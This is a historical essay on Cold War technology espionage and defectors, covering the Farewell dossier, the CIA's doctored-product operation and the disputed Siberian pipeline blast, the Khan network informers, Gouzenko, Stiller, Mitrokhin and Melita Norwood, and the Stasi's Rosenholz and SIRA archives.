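Weiss says Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents, while Oleson says about 4,000 pages, which would be much less material. Both say the papers named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB posts and contained more than 100 leads to people Line X had recruited. If the white paper's estimate of nearly 300 Line X officers abroad is right, Vetrov exposed around two-thirds of them.

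The thefts covered radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors. In one case described in the white paper, Soviet engineers used documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter as the technical basis for their own new radars. Soviet assessors estimated that this saved five years of development. The documents also helped the Soviets design countermeasures against the F-18.

The papers also showed that Soviet computing was further behind than the CIA had believed. Their list of unmet requirements showed what Soviet industry badly wanted but could not make.

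According to Weiss, Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements. The white paper says about a third of all requirements were wholly or partly met each year. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because Weiss is describing one collector and the white paper is describing all of them. Weiss may also be counting over a longer period. Both figures came from Soviet officials who had reasons to make the programme look good. The white paper warns that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, although it describes these particular estimates as conservative.

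Vetrov's knowledge of the GRU had a large gap. The officers he named belonged to the KGB, but the white paper estimates that the GRU met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for five important defence industries, including missiles, communications and nuclear technology. Someone at KGB headquarters could learn from copies of the commission's yearly report how much the GRU was collecting, but not who its agents were.

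### Expulsions and a new CIA unit

Oleson writes that Vetrov cut short the careers of agents including Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who gave the KGB information on the Ariane rocket, and Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm. Rotsch had been spying since 1967. Oleson also credits Vetrov with the arrest of Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, but this is less certain because the white paper lists Gerhardt as a GRU agent.

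France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983, and other countries followed. Weiss puts the total at about 200 intelligence officers and sources expelled or compromised. Oleson counts about 150 expulsions outside France and says the KGB recalled another 200 officers before anyone could arrest or expel them. Oleson's figures and the 47 from France add up to almost 400, well above the number of Line X officers thought to be abroad, so the total either includes other kinds of officer or is too high.

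Technology transfer went from a neglected subject to a priority in Washington, and the CIA set up a centre to work on it. The CIA's *PFIAB Strategic and Military Task Force Briefing on Technology Transfer Problem* (1982) shows that the centre was running by 8 April 1982, when its chief briefed a group of presidential advisers. Congress received a report on the Soviet programme the following month.

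Weiss writes that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover", but the white paper describes a programme that was still growing, with over 3,500 requirements fully met in 1976–80 and more than 5,000 expected for 1981–85. Much of the white paper's data must come from before the expulsions, and it argued for tighter controls, which was a reason to stress the danger. But Weiss concedes that some GRU officers escaped exposure. His narrower claim, that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed, is easier to accept.

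### Products designed to fail

In January 1982 Weiss met William Casey, the director of the CIA, and proposed supplying some of the items on Line X's list of unmet requirements. The CIA would prepare versions that would pass inspection but fail later, and let the KGB obtain them. Weiss argued that the plan would succeed even if the KGB found out, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything Line X had collected, including the genuine items.

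Casey liked the plan and Reagan approved it. The CIA managed the work overseas, the FBI handled the American side, and companies helped alter the products. Weiss reports that doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. In a story that Oleson repeats, Texas Instruments let the KGB intercept a shipment in Rotterdam containing a chip-testing machine rigged to work for a few months before causing trouble.

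Most of the evidence for these successes comes from Americans who took part in the operation or admired it. Weiss says the Soviet side never detected the programme, but Oleson quotes an account in which Soviet officials eventually realised they had been stealing fakes and no longer knew which equipment to trust. Weiss's list also includes at least one doubtful item, the claim that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected. Soviet collectors had been gathering unclassified NASA shuttle documents since the mid-1970s, years before Weiss met Casey, so a resemblance to American designs doesn't show that the deception worked.

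### The disputed pipeline explosion

The most famous claim about the operation is that it blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The story comes from *At the Abyss*, a memoir by Thomas Reed, who had worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff. In Reed's version, which Oleson retells, the Soviet Union tried to buy pipeline control software in the United States. When the seller refused, the KGB set out to steal the software from a Canadian company. Vetrov's papers had alerted the CIA, which added hidden instructions to the code. The software ran normally for several months, then raised the pressure far beyond what the welds could bear. Reed calls the explosion the largest non-nuclear one ever seen from space. Weiss supposedly told alarmed colleagues at the White House that there was nothing to worry about.

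Reed was well placed to hear about such an operation. Weiss's article also mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, which suggests pipeline equipment was among the targets. The Soviet government might well have kept quiet about an explosion in a remote part of Siberia.

The case against the story is stronger. The political scientist Thomas Rid found no press reports from 1982 confirming the explosion, although the press reported other Soviet pipeline accidents in those years. A former KGB official denied that it happened, and the US government has released no evidence for it. Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion, even though in Reed's story Weiss was the one who knew what had caused it.

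The timing also casts doubt on the explosion. Different versions place it anywhere from April to the end of October 1982. Weiss made his proposal in January, and Oleson says shipments began a few months into the year. Reed says the software was set to run for four or five months before it failed. Only the later dates leave enough time for these steps. The explosion is therefore unproven, and the versions that put it in the spring or early summer are very unlikely.

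### The end of the channel

Vetrov missed a meeting with his French contact in February 1982 because he was in custody for a reason unrelated to the leak. Weiss says only that he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park and also stabbed a woman, who survived. In Oleson's fuller account, Vetrov was in a parked car with his lover, a KGB secretary, when the officer knocked on the window. Vetrov thought he was about to be arrested and attacked him, then tried to kill the secretary to cover up the murder.

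A court sentenced Vetrov to 12 years in prison, apparently without knowing that he was a spy. Weiss says that the investigation that followed revealed his espionage. Oleson blames a careless letter Vetrov wrote to his wife, which led the KGB to interrogate him. The Soviet authorities executed him in January 1983. His channel had lasted less than a year. The West learned how it ended from another KGB officer, Vitaly Yurchenko, who defected in 1985.

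That year, material from the dossier appeared in the French press. Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been working for the CIA from the start, and that the Americans had used him to find out whether France would share what it received. Weiss says this is why Mitterrand dismissed Yves Bonnet, the head of the DST. Oleson gives another possible reason. Bonnet had planned to publish the story as a warning to Soviet intelligence, and Mitterrand apparently took the leaks as an attempt to embarrass him.

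Any service that accepts a volunteer has to consider whether someone else sent him. The dates count against Mitterrand's theory that the CIA designed the operation to test him. Vetrov made his offer in 1980 and delivered his first documents in March 1981, two months before Mitterrand won the presidency.

### Urs Tinner and the Khan network

An organisation can have an informer inside it even if it doesn't keep the kind of paperwork Directorate T did. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands, where he had access to secret technology for enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) blames what he was able to do with that access on poor security and on deliberate and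 unwitting help from his former teachers and colleagues. Khan went on to lead Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and built a supplier network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

Three of those suppliers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, were Swiss. They made parts for Libya's centrifuges while also working for the CIA. In 2003 the authorities seized a shipment of centrifuge parts for Libya at the Italian port of Taranto, and Libya then gave up its weapons programme. Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Talks* (2009) reports that Urs Tinner later said on Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the delivery and had sabotaged equipment.

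When the Tinners began to help the CIA is unclear. Press reports put Urs's recruitment in 2000 or 2001. George Tenet, CIA director at the time of the seizure, wrote that the agency began to gain access to the network in the late 1990s (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), but that access may not have come through the Tinners. In court in 2012, Friedrich said that he had made the first contact himself, and described a $1 million contract, dated 18 June 2003, with a CIA front company. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, write in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that his answers made it sound as if the co-operation had begun only that year. But a contract can formalise an existing arrangement, and the later date suited the family's plea bargain, which covered crimes up to June 2003.

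Urs Tinner was a less complete source than Vetrov, who had summaries of a whole programme. The Tinners knew only their own parts of Khan's scattered business, and they had crimes to hide. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008), they apparently never told the CIA that they held designs for nuclear weapons. Inside Story relays a claim by an unnamed European intelligence official that Urs persuaded his father and brother to keep supplying Khan while he was informing on Khan. That might have been necessary to protect his position, profitable, or both.

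The Swiss court did not accept that the Tinners' help had been important in breaking up the network, because they had refused to explain in any detail what they had done for the CIA. It concluded that they had acted mainly out of fear and a need for money, at a time when Khan's deputy was slow to pay them. The judges had little evidence to check the family's story against, because the Swiss government, under American pressure, had secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 computer files, including records of the Tinners' links to the CIA. Some copies survived, and the court convicted all three men.

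### Frits Veerman's warning

Someone had raised the alarm about Khan almost thirty years earlier. Frits Veerman was a technical photographer at FDO, the Dutch engineering company where Khan worked. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an official inquiry into how the state had treated Veerman, reconstructs what he did next:

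- **1975.** Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing seemed to happen, he called again.
- **1976.** During a car journey he told his supervisor, in general terms, that he was surprised at a foreign colleague's access to enrichment technology. He was cautious because the supervisor and Khan got on well.
- **September 1976.** He described his suspicions in detail to the parent company's management, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, in the room. Khan had left the country about nine months earlier.

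The usual description of Veerman as a whistleblower whom everyone ignored is therefore a little too simple. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan in the telephone calls. Accounts of when he gave his warning also conflict. In 1980 Veerman told the police that he had informed his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but two official investigations date his warning to September 1976. Still, even an anonymous call about a foreigner working near secret centrifuges gave the company enough information to check who had access to them.

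The company and the security service had less excuse after September 1976. In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman from abroad, asking for photographs of material that was a state secret. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. According to a BVD record of Veerman's account two years later, a director told him the letter would be dangerous for the company if the police got hold of it, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman kept it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that he was dismissed because of his reports, a minister told parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2020).

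The BVD's files contain no further conversation with Veerman until July 1979, almost three years after the meeting with management. He then handed over Khan's letters and a tape recording. A government working group reported on the affair that October. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the group said it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data.

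Veerman said that the BVD had also pressured him to keep quiet. In the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beslissing op klacht*, the minister rejected his complaint for lack of evidence but praised him for speaking up. The SP, a Dutch political party, alleges in *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) that the secret services let Khan go free. The ministry's inquiry did not settle that question, because it dealt with Veerman's treatment. The criminal file on Khan might have helped, but it has been missing since at least 2005.

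## Defectors who brought names and notes: Gouzenko, Stiller and Mitrokhin

Vetrov stayed in his job, so the French could ask him for more information. A defector usually can't go back for more, so his new hosts have only what he remembers and what he brought with him. His old service starts limiting the damage as soon as it notices he has gone.

Memories are the easiest thing for a defector to carry, but they fade and are hard to check. Original documents are much more convincing because investigators can compare handwriting, dates and details, but someone leaving in a hurry can take only a few. Someone who copies files by hand over many years can bring far more, but those copies are poor evidence in court.

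A defector's job matters as much as the material he brings. An officer who runs agents knows those few people by name. A cipher clerk sees everything his section sends, but the messages often contain only cover names. An archivist can read decades of cases from around the world but may not have access to the newest ones.

### Igor Gouzenko and the Ottawa embassy

Igor Gouzenko came to Canada in June 1943 as cipher clerk to Colonel Zabotin, the Soviet military attaché, who ran the GRU's spies there. He enciphered Zabotin's telegrams to Moscow and deciphered the replies in a room with barred windows behind a double steel door. After he made some small mistakes, his superiors wanted to send him home, but he didn't want to go.

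On the night of 5 September 1945, Gouzenko walked out with papers from his office. Canada Declassified, a University of Toronto collection of released records, counts 109 documents. They included pages about an earlier spy network that Zabotin had torn out of his notebook and told Gouzenko to burn, according to the Canadian Royal Commission (1946) that investigated the affair.

The Canadian government was reluctant to take Gouzenko in. Officials told the prime minister, Mackenzie King, that he was distraught and might kill himself. King wanted someone to watch the flat. If Gouzenko killed himself, King wanted the local police to deal with it and the government to secure the documents, according to The Discover Blog's *Igor Gouzenko and the Start of the Cold War*. That night men from the embassy broke into the flat while the family hid with a neighbour. The next day Gouzenko showed his papers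 to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and the government stopped hesitating.

The papers and Gouzenko's memory were most useful together. Five handwritten sheets among the documents summarised secret telegrams that another government had sent to Canada. Zabotin had wired their contents to Moscow on 5 September and put the sheets in the safe, and Gouzenko took them out that evening. Emma Woikin, a cipher clerk at Canada's Department of External Affairs, admitted the handwriting was hers.

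Woikin said she had started spying in the summer of 1945, but an embassy mailing list credited her with material from November and December 1944. Gouzenko also remembered a telegram about using a dentist's washroom as a hiding place. When the Royal Commission questioned Woikin about the dentist's office, she answered, "Seeing that you know that, I did." She described leaving information under the lid of the lavatory tank. She pleaded guilty in April 1946.

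Gouzenko's job also limited what he could expose. The embassy had five cipher clerks, one each for the KGB, the GRU, the diplomats, the trade office and the Communist Party's representative, and each used a cipher the others did not know. The commissioners could investigate only Zabotin's network in detail. Gouzenko believed the KGB's network, under the embassy's second secretary, Vitali Pavlov, was older and larger.

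He knew about it mainly because the two services interfered with each other's work. Zabotin once asked Pavlov about a possible recruit called Norman, and Pavlov told him to leave Norman alone because the KGB was working with him. Another time, two men from the trade office asked the Canadian patent office about radar, which was secret, and the police briefly held them. Zabotin blamed Pavlov and complained to Moscow about "hooligan methods". The replies led him to conclude that the GRU had a second network in Canada that nobody had told him about. From incidents like these, the commissioners could tell that other networks existed, but not who belonged to them or whether they were still operating.

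Gouzenko spent a year at GRU headquarters in Moscow before going to Ottawa. He remembered hearing there of a Soviet spy in Britain with the cover name ELLI, but he did not know who it was. Four decades later, British officials were still briefing the prime minister's office on the question of ELLI's identity in a confidential note, the Cabinet Office's *Security* (2023), which the government recently released.

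### Alan Nunn May

The best-known spy in Gouzenko's papers was ALEK, the British physicist Alan Nunn May. He worked in Montreal for Tube Alloys, the British nuclear weapons project. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer summaries of the research, official reports and tiny samples of two kinds of uranium. In a statement dictated shortly before he died and quoted in The Independent, he said he could borrow anything from the laboratory's library of research documents. The officer took the documents to Ottawa, copied them and brought them back.

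The authorities let Nunn May return to London and followed him for several months, hoping he would lead them to his Soviet contacts, but he did not. Moscow had probably already warned its officers. Around the middle of September, Woikin's contact had told her that there was "some trouble" and that they would not meet again. Canadian police arrested 11 people early on 15 February 1946, and five days later Moscow admitted that some of the attaché's staff had received secret information, according to Legion Magazine. Police arrested Nunn May in March. He pleaded guilty on 1 May and served less than seven years of a ten-year sentence.

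Gouzenko's papers came from Ottawa, but Nunn May had started passing secrets in Cambridge. Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Alan Nunn May* describes a memorandum he gave a Soviet diplomat in 1942 on the state of the nuclear project and on British and American plans. The lag between his first leak and his exposure was therefore about three years, not the few months the Canadian evidence suggests.

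The National Archives' *Alan NUNN MAY* notes that Nunn May admitted spying but never said how he had been recruited or who else was involved. In 1949 he told William Skardon, the MI5 interrogator who later questioned Fuchs, only that the person Skardon was looking for was out of reach. *Mystery over UK atomic spy solved*, a news report on MI5 papers released much later, identifies the recruiter as a scientist named Broda who had worked at the same Cambridge laboratory. This was Engelbert Broda, whose former wife Nunn May married in 1953.

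### Werner Stiller

Werner Stiller ran agents himself, so he knew real names. He was a physicist and a first lieutenant in the science and technology branch of the HVA, the foreign intelligence arm of East Germany's state security ministry, the Stasi. His section dealt with nuclear and other scientific research. In 1978 he contacted the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, through Helga Michnowski, a waitress whose brother lived in the West. On the evening of 18 January 1979 he took papers from his department's safe and used a doctored official pass to cross into West Berlin at Friedrichstrasse station.

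The arrests began within a day. Published counts vary, but about 17 people were arrested and about 15 others fled to East Germany. Police in Göttingen arrested Karl Hauffe, a chemistry professor. Reiner Fülle, an accountant at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, broke away when the officer escorting him slipped on ice. He reached the Soviet military mission in Baden-Baden, which smuggled him east in a crate.

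These agents could flee because any open defection alerts the service that has been betrayed. Once Stiller had disappeared, the HVA could work out which agents he might know and tell them to leave. Vetrov, by contrast, passed information to the French for most of a year without the KGB noticing. Sudden flight made a suspect look guilty, but nobody could then question him about what he had taken.

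Stiller naming someone did not prove that the person was a spy, either. French police arrested Rolf Dobbertin, an East German physicist working in Paris whom Stiller had named. Dobbertin insisted that he had passed on only published science. One court sentenced him to 12 years in 1990, and another acquitted him the following year.

One of Stiller's most useful contributions was identifying Markus Wolf, the head of the HVA, from memory in a photograph that Swedish police had taken of an unknown visitor to Stockholm in 1978. Western services had no other recent photograph that they knew showed Wolf. But Stiller knew far less about the HVA's political and military spies than about his own branch, and many of them kept spying until East Germany collapsed and investigators got hold of its files.

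### Vasili Mitrokhin's notes

Mitrokhin worked for the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate from 1948 to 1984, mostly in its archive. He first offered his material to the Americans, who did not take it. On 24 March 1992 he walked into the British embassy in a Baltic capital, and on 9 April he returned with ten envelopes containing more than 2,000 typed pages. These details come from *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies.

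The whole archive included ten typed "chapters", 27 further envelopes and 107 exercise books of handwritten notes. The American chapter alone ran to 800 pages, and one envelope had details of 645 agents and contacts. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, brought Mitrokhin and his family to Britain late in 1992. In *The Spy Scandal*, Lashmar and Sengupta (1999) write that MI6 officers posing as workmen dug up six trunks in the garden of his country house, but MI6 told the committee that he handed over the archive himself, in April and June. The committee's version is probably more reliable, because the committee had access to the agencies' papers.

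Mitrokhin's notes were much broader than what Gouzenko or Stiller could offer. They led to more than 3,500 counterintelligence reports for 36 countries. The count of Directorate T's American agents that Oleson quotes also comes from them. Lashmar and Sengupta mention a British aircraft engineer, codenamed ACE, who gave the KGB a large quantity of technical data and blueprints.

Mitrokhin's notes were broad, but he stopped work in 1984, so they were already eight years old when he defected and did not cover anyone recruited later. He often could not clarify a passage for MI5, because he had copied other officers' paperwork and had not been involved in the cases. The notes gave MI5 more than 200 British leads, but most of the new ones were of limited or marginal importance, and many others concerned people who were dead or had already been prosecuted.

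Old notes could still help with a current case. Some related to Michael John Smith, whom a British court convicted in 1993 of offences committed between 1990 and 1992.

### What Melita Norwood passed on

Norwood became a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association in 1932. The following year she met Andrew Rothstein, who linked the British Communist Party with Moscow, and offered to help. Times Higher Education's *The Spy Who Came in From the Co-op* (2009), a review of David Burke's biography of Norwood, dates her recruitment to 1934. Spartacus Educational's *Melita Norwood* gives 1935 and says she was involved with a spy ring at the Woolwich Arsenal, a weapons factory in London. Police arrested the ring's three leaders in January 1938, but MI5 failed to identify her.

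By 1945 she was secretary to the chairman of the association, which was doing secret research for Tube Alloys. She told Burke that she sometimes made an extra carbon copy when typing, and that she also photographed documents.

The association's main nuclear research was on "canning", the metal sleeve around the uranium fuel in a reactor. The sleeve has to keep water away from the uranium, hold in radioactive products, and let heat out without absorbing too many of the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

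Sources disagree about how much this helped the Soviet Union. Burke ranks Norwood above Kim Philby in importance to Moscow by 1942, and considers her information in 1947 at least as valuable as Klaus Fuchs's. The review also mentions an American assumption that she sped up Soviet research by four years. MI5 told the committee that she saved the Soviet Union a few weeks at most. The first Soviet reactor copied an American one. The United States had refused to share its reactor technology with Britain, which then developed a different kind of canning.

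MI5's estimate is more convincing for the bomb, because it is based on the association's work, which had nothing to do with weapon design, where Fuchs did the most damage. The estimate covers little of the rest of Norwood's career, which lasted until she retired in 1972, and MI5 had an obvious reason to play down a spy it had failed to stop. The KGB certainly valued her. When she visited the Soviet Union in 1979, she received the Order of the Red Banner and a pension, which came by post in cash until she asked for it to stop.

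### MI5's suspicions before 1992

MI5 had first taken an interest in Norwood in 1933, around the time she met Rothstein. The committee's annexes show what it did each time her name came up again:

| Year | What MI5 knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | It had doubts about her communist associations but could not confirm them | Gave her clearance for secret papers |
| 1951 | Further investigation had raised new concerns | Withdrew her clearance |
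| 1962 | She came up for vetting again | Refused clearance |
| 1965–66 | New information, including Venona decrypts about a spy called TINA | Concluded that she had been a spy, but did not interview her |
| 1992–93 | Mitrokhin's notes about a spy called HOLA | Again did not interview her |

The withdrawal in 1951 had little practical effect, because her authorised access had ended in September 1949 along with the association's secret contract. In the 1960s MI5 did not question Norwood because this would have revealed what it knew and endangered other investigations. According to Mitrokhin's notes, she recruited a civil servant, codenamed HUNT, in 1967, a year after MI5 had decided that she was a spy. MI5 later identified him as a junior official who had done unclassified work and had since died.

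### From Mitrokhin's notes to the front page

Mitrokhin's notes about HOLA reached MI5's spy investigators in June 1992 and matched their predecessors' conclusion about TINA. For about a year, MI5 considered his material too secret to use in an interview.

By mid-1993 the restrictions had eased, and the officer handling the case asked MI5's legal adviser about questioning Norwood. A confession was the only realistic way to get usable evidence, and the adviser doubted that a committed communist would provide one. He also warned that people might accuse MI5 of harassing an old lady. The investigators decided not to interview her for the time being. They then turned to other cases, and nobody did anything further about Norwood between November 1993 and August 1998.

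Plans for a book revived the case. Mitrokhin had made publication a condition of his co-operation, and in 1996 the Foreign Secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, approved a book by him and the Cambridge historian Christopher Andrew. Norwood appeared in the draft. In March 1999 MI5 finally asked the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, whether it should seek a prosecution. He replied that the last opportunity had been in 1992, and that a court would now stop the trial as an abuse of process because the authorities had known about her for so long and done nothing.

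The book was supposed to call her only HOLA. But in June the journalist David Rose, who was making a BBC series on espionage, told MI6 that his team had identified her. They had used Rose's research in Washington and details from *The Haunted Wood*, Weinstein and Vassiliev's book based on their work in Soviet files. With a surname and an initial, they found her through the London telephone book and the electoral register. MI6 had given the BBC most of the text of Andrew's book, and the committee left open whether this had helped the team identify her.

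In an interview with Rose on 10 August, Norwood admitted that she was HOLA. Officials then had little reason to keep her name out of the book. The Times published her name on 11 September 1999, when she was 87.

### The parliamentary inquiry

Two days later the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, invited the Intelligence and Security Committee to investigate. The committee praised the operation to bring Mitrokhin out but strongly criticized what followed. MI5 said it had never decided against prosecuting Norwood. The committee replied that a member of MI5's staff had in effect done so in 1993, by neither interviewing her nor looking for evidence. MI5 also did not consult the government's lawyers that year, which the committee called a "serious failure". Stella Rimington, then MI5's director general, could not remember anyone briefing her on the case.

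The committee considered losing track of the case for five years a further serious failure. It also thought MI5 should have talked to Norwood in 1999, if only for the historical record. Stephen Lander, by then the director general, said MI5 would have gained nothing from it.

Officials had also misinformed ministers or failed to consult them. When they asked the Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, to approve publication in March 1999, they wrongly told him that Straw was clearing the British chapters. In July a working group of officials agreed to consult Straw about interviewing Norwood before the BBC did, but nobody asked him.

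The government accepted the conclusions about Norwood's case and admitted that communication between officials had broken down. In mitigation, it said that MI5 had fewer people working on espionage after the Cold War, had just taken on new duties against Irish terrorism, and had given possible current spies priority over an old case. It also repeated MI5's view that an interview would have been pointless.

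The argument about priorities is reasonable for detective work, but it doesn't explain why MI5 failed to ask the government's lawyers for advice. In 1999 that took one letter, and the lawyers answered in 12 days. After the scandal, MI5 agreed that for a trial period of a year it would send those lawyers all material relevant to prosecutions. It also hired a retired officer to check every historical case.

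Even prompt action might not have led to a conviction, because the prosecution would have depended on Norwood confessing under caution. She later confessed informally to a journalist. In December 1999 the government announced that there was no prospect of prosecuting her successfully.

### How far to trust the notes

Mitrokhin brought notes, not originals, so a reader has to trust that he copied accurately and left out nothing that weakened the story. He also had a motive to distort the record, since he told MI6 that he wanted to do as much damage as possible to the old KGB and party elite.

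Critics also distrusted the way the material was released. The Independent's *Espionage*, a commentary published the week after the Norwood story broke, called it "an old ruse" to give one chosen historian exclusive access. Readers had sometimes dismissed earlier publications by Soviet intelligence defectors as government propaganda. *Everybody Needs Help Sometimes* (Riehle, 2024), a study of the people who helped these defectors publish, finds that the publications more often reflected the helper's own views.

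The government was one of those who helped Mitrokhin. MI6 nominated Andrew, whom it considered reliable, and arranged the project so that it kept control of the papers. Mitrokhin was unhappy with the book because he had wanted the whole archive published.

These are good reasons for caution about which stories the book told, but weaker reasons to think the notes were false. Before accepting Mitrokhin as genuine, British intelligence checked the British chapter against spy cases MI5 already knew about. His account of HOLA matched the Venona evidence on TINA, which the Americans had obtained independently, and Norwood then confirmed it herself. HUNT turned out to be a real civil servant, although the notes had garbled his name.

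The conviction of Robert Lipka was the most public test of Mitrokhin's notes. Lipka had sold secrets to the KGB while working as a young clerk at the NSA in the 1960s, and the notes led the FBI to him about 25 years after he had left. An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer got Lipka to talk about his past, so prosecutors could rely on his own words. What investigators found agreed with the notes, and the FBI arrested him in 1996. MI5 worried that Mitrokhin might have to testify, which would have revealed his defection, but Lipka pleaded guilty in 1997 and was sentenced to 18 years.

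Tony Blair, the prime minister, told Parliament in June 2000 that the authenticity of Mitrokhin's information had been "proved beyond doubt" (Hansard, 2000). That is justified if it means that Mitrokhin copied from real KGB files, but it does not make every entry in those files true. KGB officers could exaggerate their successes, and a person could appear in a file merely because the KGB hoped to recruit them. The KGB also doubted some of its own sources. The book named John Symonds, a former London detective, as an agent, but Mitrokhin's notes show that the KGB did not trust him.

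To protect people in this position, Rifkind had insisted that the book not name anyone the KGB had targeted unless a court had convicted them or they had agreed. Outsiders could not check Mitrokhin's notes until 2014, when an archive in Cambridge opened part of the collection. The notes on Norwood take up two pages, according to The Herald. The KGB files Mitrokhin copied from remain closed in Moscow.

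## Archives and honours that revealed spies decades later

East Germany, unlike the Soviet Union, left no successor with a reason to protect its spies. In October 1990 it became part of West Germany, the country most of them had spied on.

Officers of the HVA, East Germany's foreign intelligence service, began destroying evidence in November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall fell. *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality* (Müller-Enbergs and Friis, 2012) reports that they sent away about a hundred truckloads of shredded paper. Protesters took over the Stasi's headquarters in January 1990, but a small group of HVA officers got permission to go on shredding. About 13,000 of the service's 63,000 case files survive, and most of those are unimportant.

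The officers failed to destroy every copy of their search aids. One that survived was a card index, preserved on microfilm and now known as Rosenholz ("rosewood"). Another was SIRA, a database of incoming reports, which researchers could read from December 1998. Neither contains the stolen documents, but researchers can use the two together to work out who delivered what.

### From a report to a name

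The four main parts of SIRA listed essentially all the information that the HVA obtained worldwide, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. Rosenholz consists of three kinds of record. Each kind lacks something that another supplies:

| Record | What it gives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SIRA entry | Date, keywords, source's cover name | Real name, the document itself |
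| Operation card | Type of case | Names and personal details |
| Person card | Real name and personal details | The person's relationship to the HVA |
| Statistical sheet | Cover name, age, sex, job, motive for spying | Real name |

All four carry the registration number of the case, so a researcher can start with a report in SIRA and look for the same number on the cards. The operation card shows whether the case concerned an agent or, for example, an institution the HVA was targeting. The person cards give real names, often several for one case, because the HVA also registered relatives, colleagues and people it was merely interested in. The researcher then checks which person fits the age, sex and job on the statistical sheet.

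This last step can fail because usually only one person in a case was the agent, and the cards rarely show which one, as Helmut Müller-Enbergs (2005) explains in an article for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Some cards have a stamp for "main person", but this could also mean someone the HVA was watching closely. Without the case file, researchers sometimes know that one person in a group was a spy but can't tell who.

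Germany received 293,000 person records, or about 280,000 without duplicates. Only about 6,000 of them concern West German agents. Perhaps 17,000 are false identities, some of which the HVA took from real West Germans without their knowledge. The software that cleaned up the scanned images sometimes changed a digit in a registration number, which can link a person to the wrong case or to none.

The film also has gaps. Nearly all surnames from "La" to "Li" are missing. The 2005 article says the film ends in December 1987, while Müller-Enbergs and his co-author later gave December 1988. The earlier date is more convincing, because the article mentions a few stray cards from the first week of 1988 and about 5,600 missing operation cards from 1988 and 1989. An electronic list covers most of those operations, but at least 6,000 people have no card.

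Finland's security police suspected the diplomat Alpo Rusi of being an agent called "Pekka", and the suspicion became public. Müller-Enbergs and Friis write that the police had misunderstood the cards and had not consulted anyone who knew how to use them. Rusi sued the Finnish state and won compensation.

### The CIA's copy

The CIA obtained the microfilm, but nobody has established how. In one account, a KGB officer sold it, and in another, someone in the HVA did. Published prices range from $65,000 to about $1 million. A Stasi record shows the film was still in East Berlin on 28 December 1989. The CIA had it by January 1993.

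That year the CIA let German counterintelligence officers copy details from the cards by hand. They had been looking for a mole at NATO headquarters whom they knew only by his cover name, "Topas". With the help of the cards, they identified him as Rainer Rupp, an official who had passed at least 1,047 secret documents to East Berlin, and arrested him in July 1993.

The German commissioner for the Stasi records asked for the cards that August. Officials refused, arguing that releasing them would endanger national security. Between 2000 and 2003 the CIA sent Germany 381 CD-ROMs covering German citizens, and researchers could access them from 2004. Few trials were likely by then because, as DW's *Files Could Shed New Light on East German Spies* (2003) reported, hundreds of agents had already been investigated and the ten-year limit for prosecuting the rest had expired.

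The archive gives an almost complete list of the roughly 1,500 West Germans who were still agents in the late 1980s, but it is much less useful for earlier decades. Most of the other agents are among the cards, but researchers still have to tell them apart from the people around them. For example, SIRA lists 499 reports from "Balkan", a woman in the West German foreign ministry, but the cards do not identify her by name.

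### How much technology the HVA took

The science and technology part of SIRA survived well enough for two economists to estimate what East Germany gained. It contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, supplied by 2,968 registered sources, whereas Werner Stiller's defection exposed a few dozen people. Half of those registered sources delivered four items or fewer, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

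Some entries show both the order and the delivery. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Sources called "Zelter" and "Joker" supplied chips and manufacturing information between May and September 1988. The working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) takes this example from the historian Kristie Macrakis, who traced the application through SIRA.

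The economists wanted to know whether such deliveries made East German industry more productive. They used the 2,000 most common keywords in SIRA to match items to 16 industries. About 100,000 items concerned computers, electronics and office machines, far more than for any other industry.

For each industry they then calculated total factor productivity, which is the output that the amount of labour and capital cannot account for. If two factories have the same machines and the same number of workers, the one that produces more has higher total factor productivity. Their basic comparison was, in simplified form:

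change in the West–East productivity gap = *b* × earlier reports about the industry + other influences

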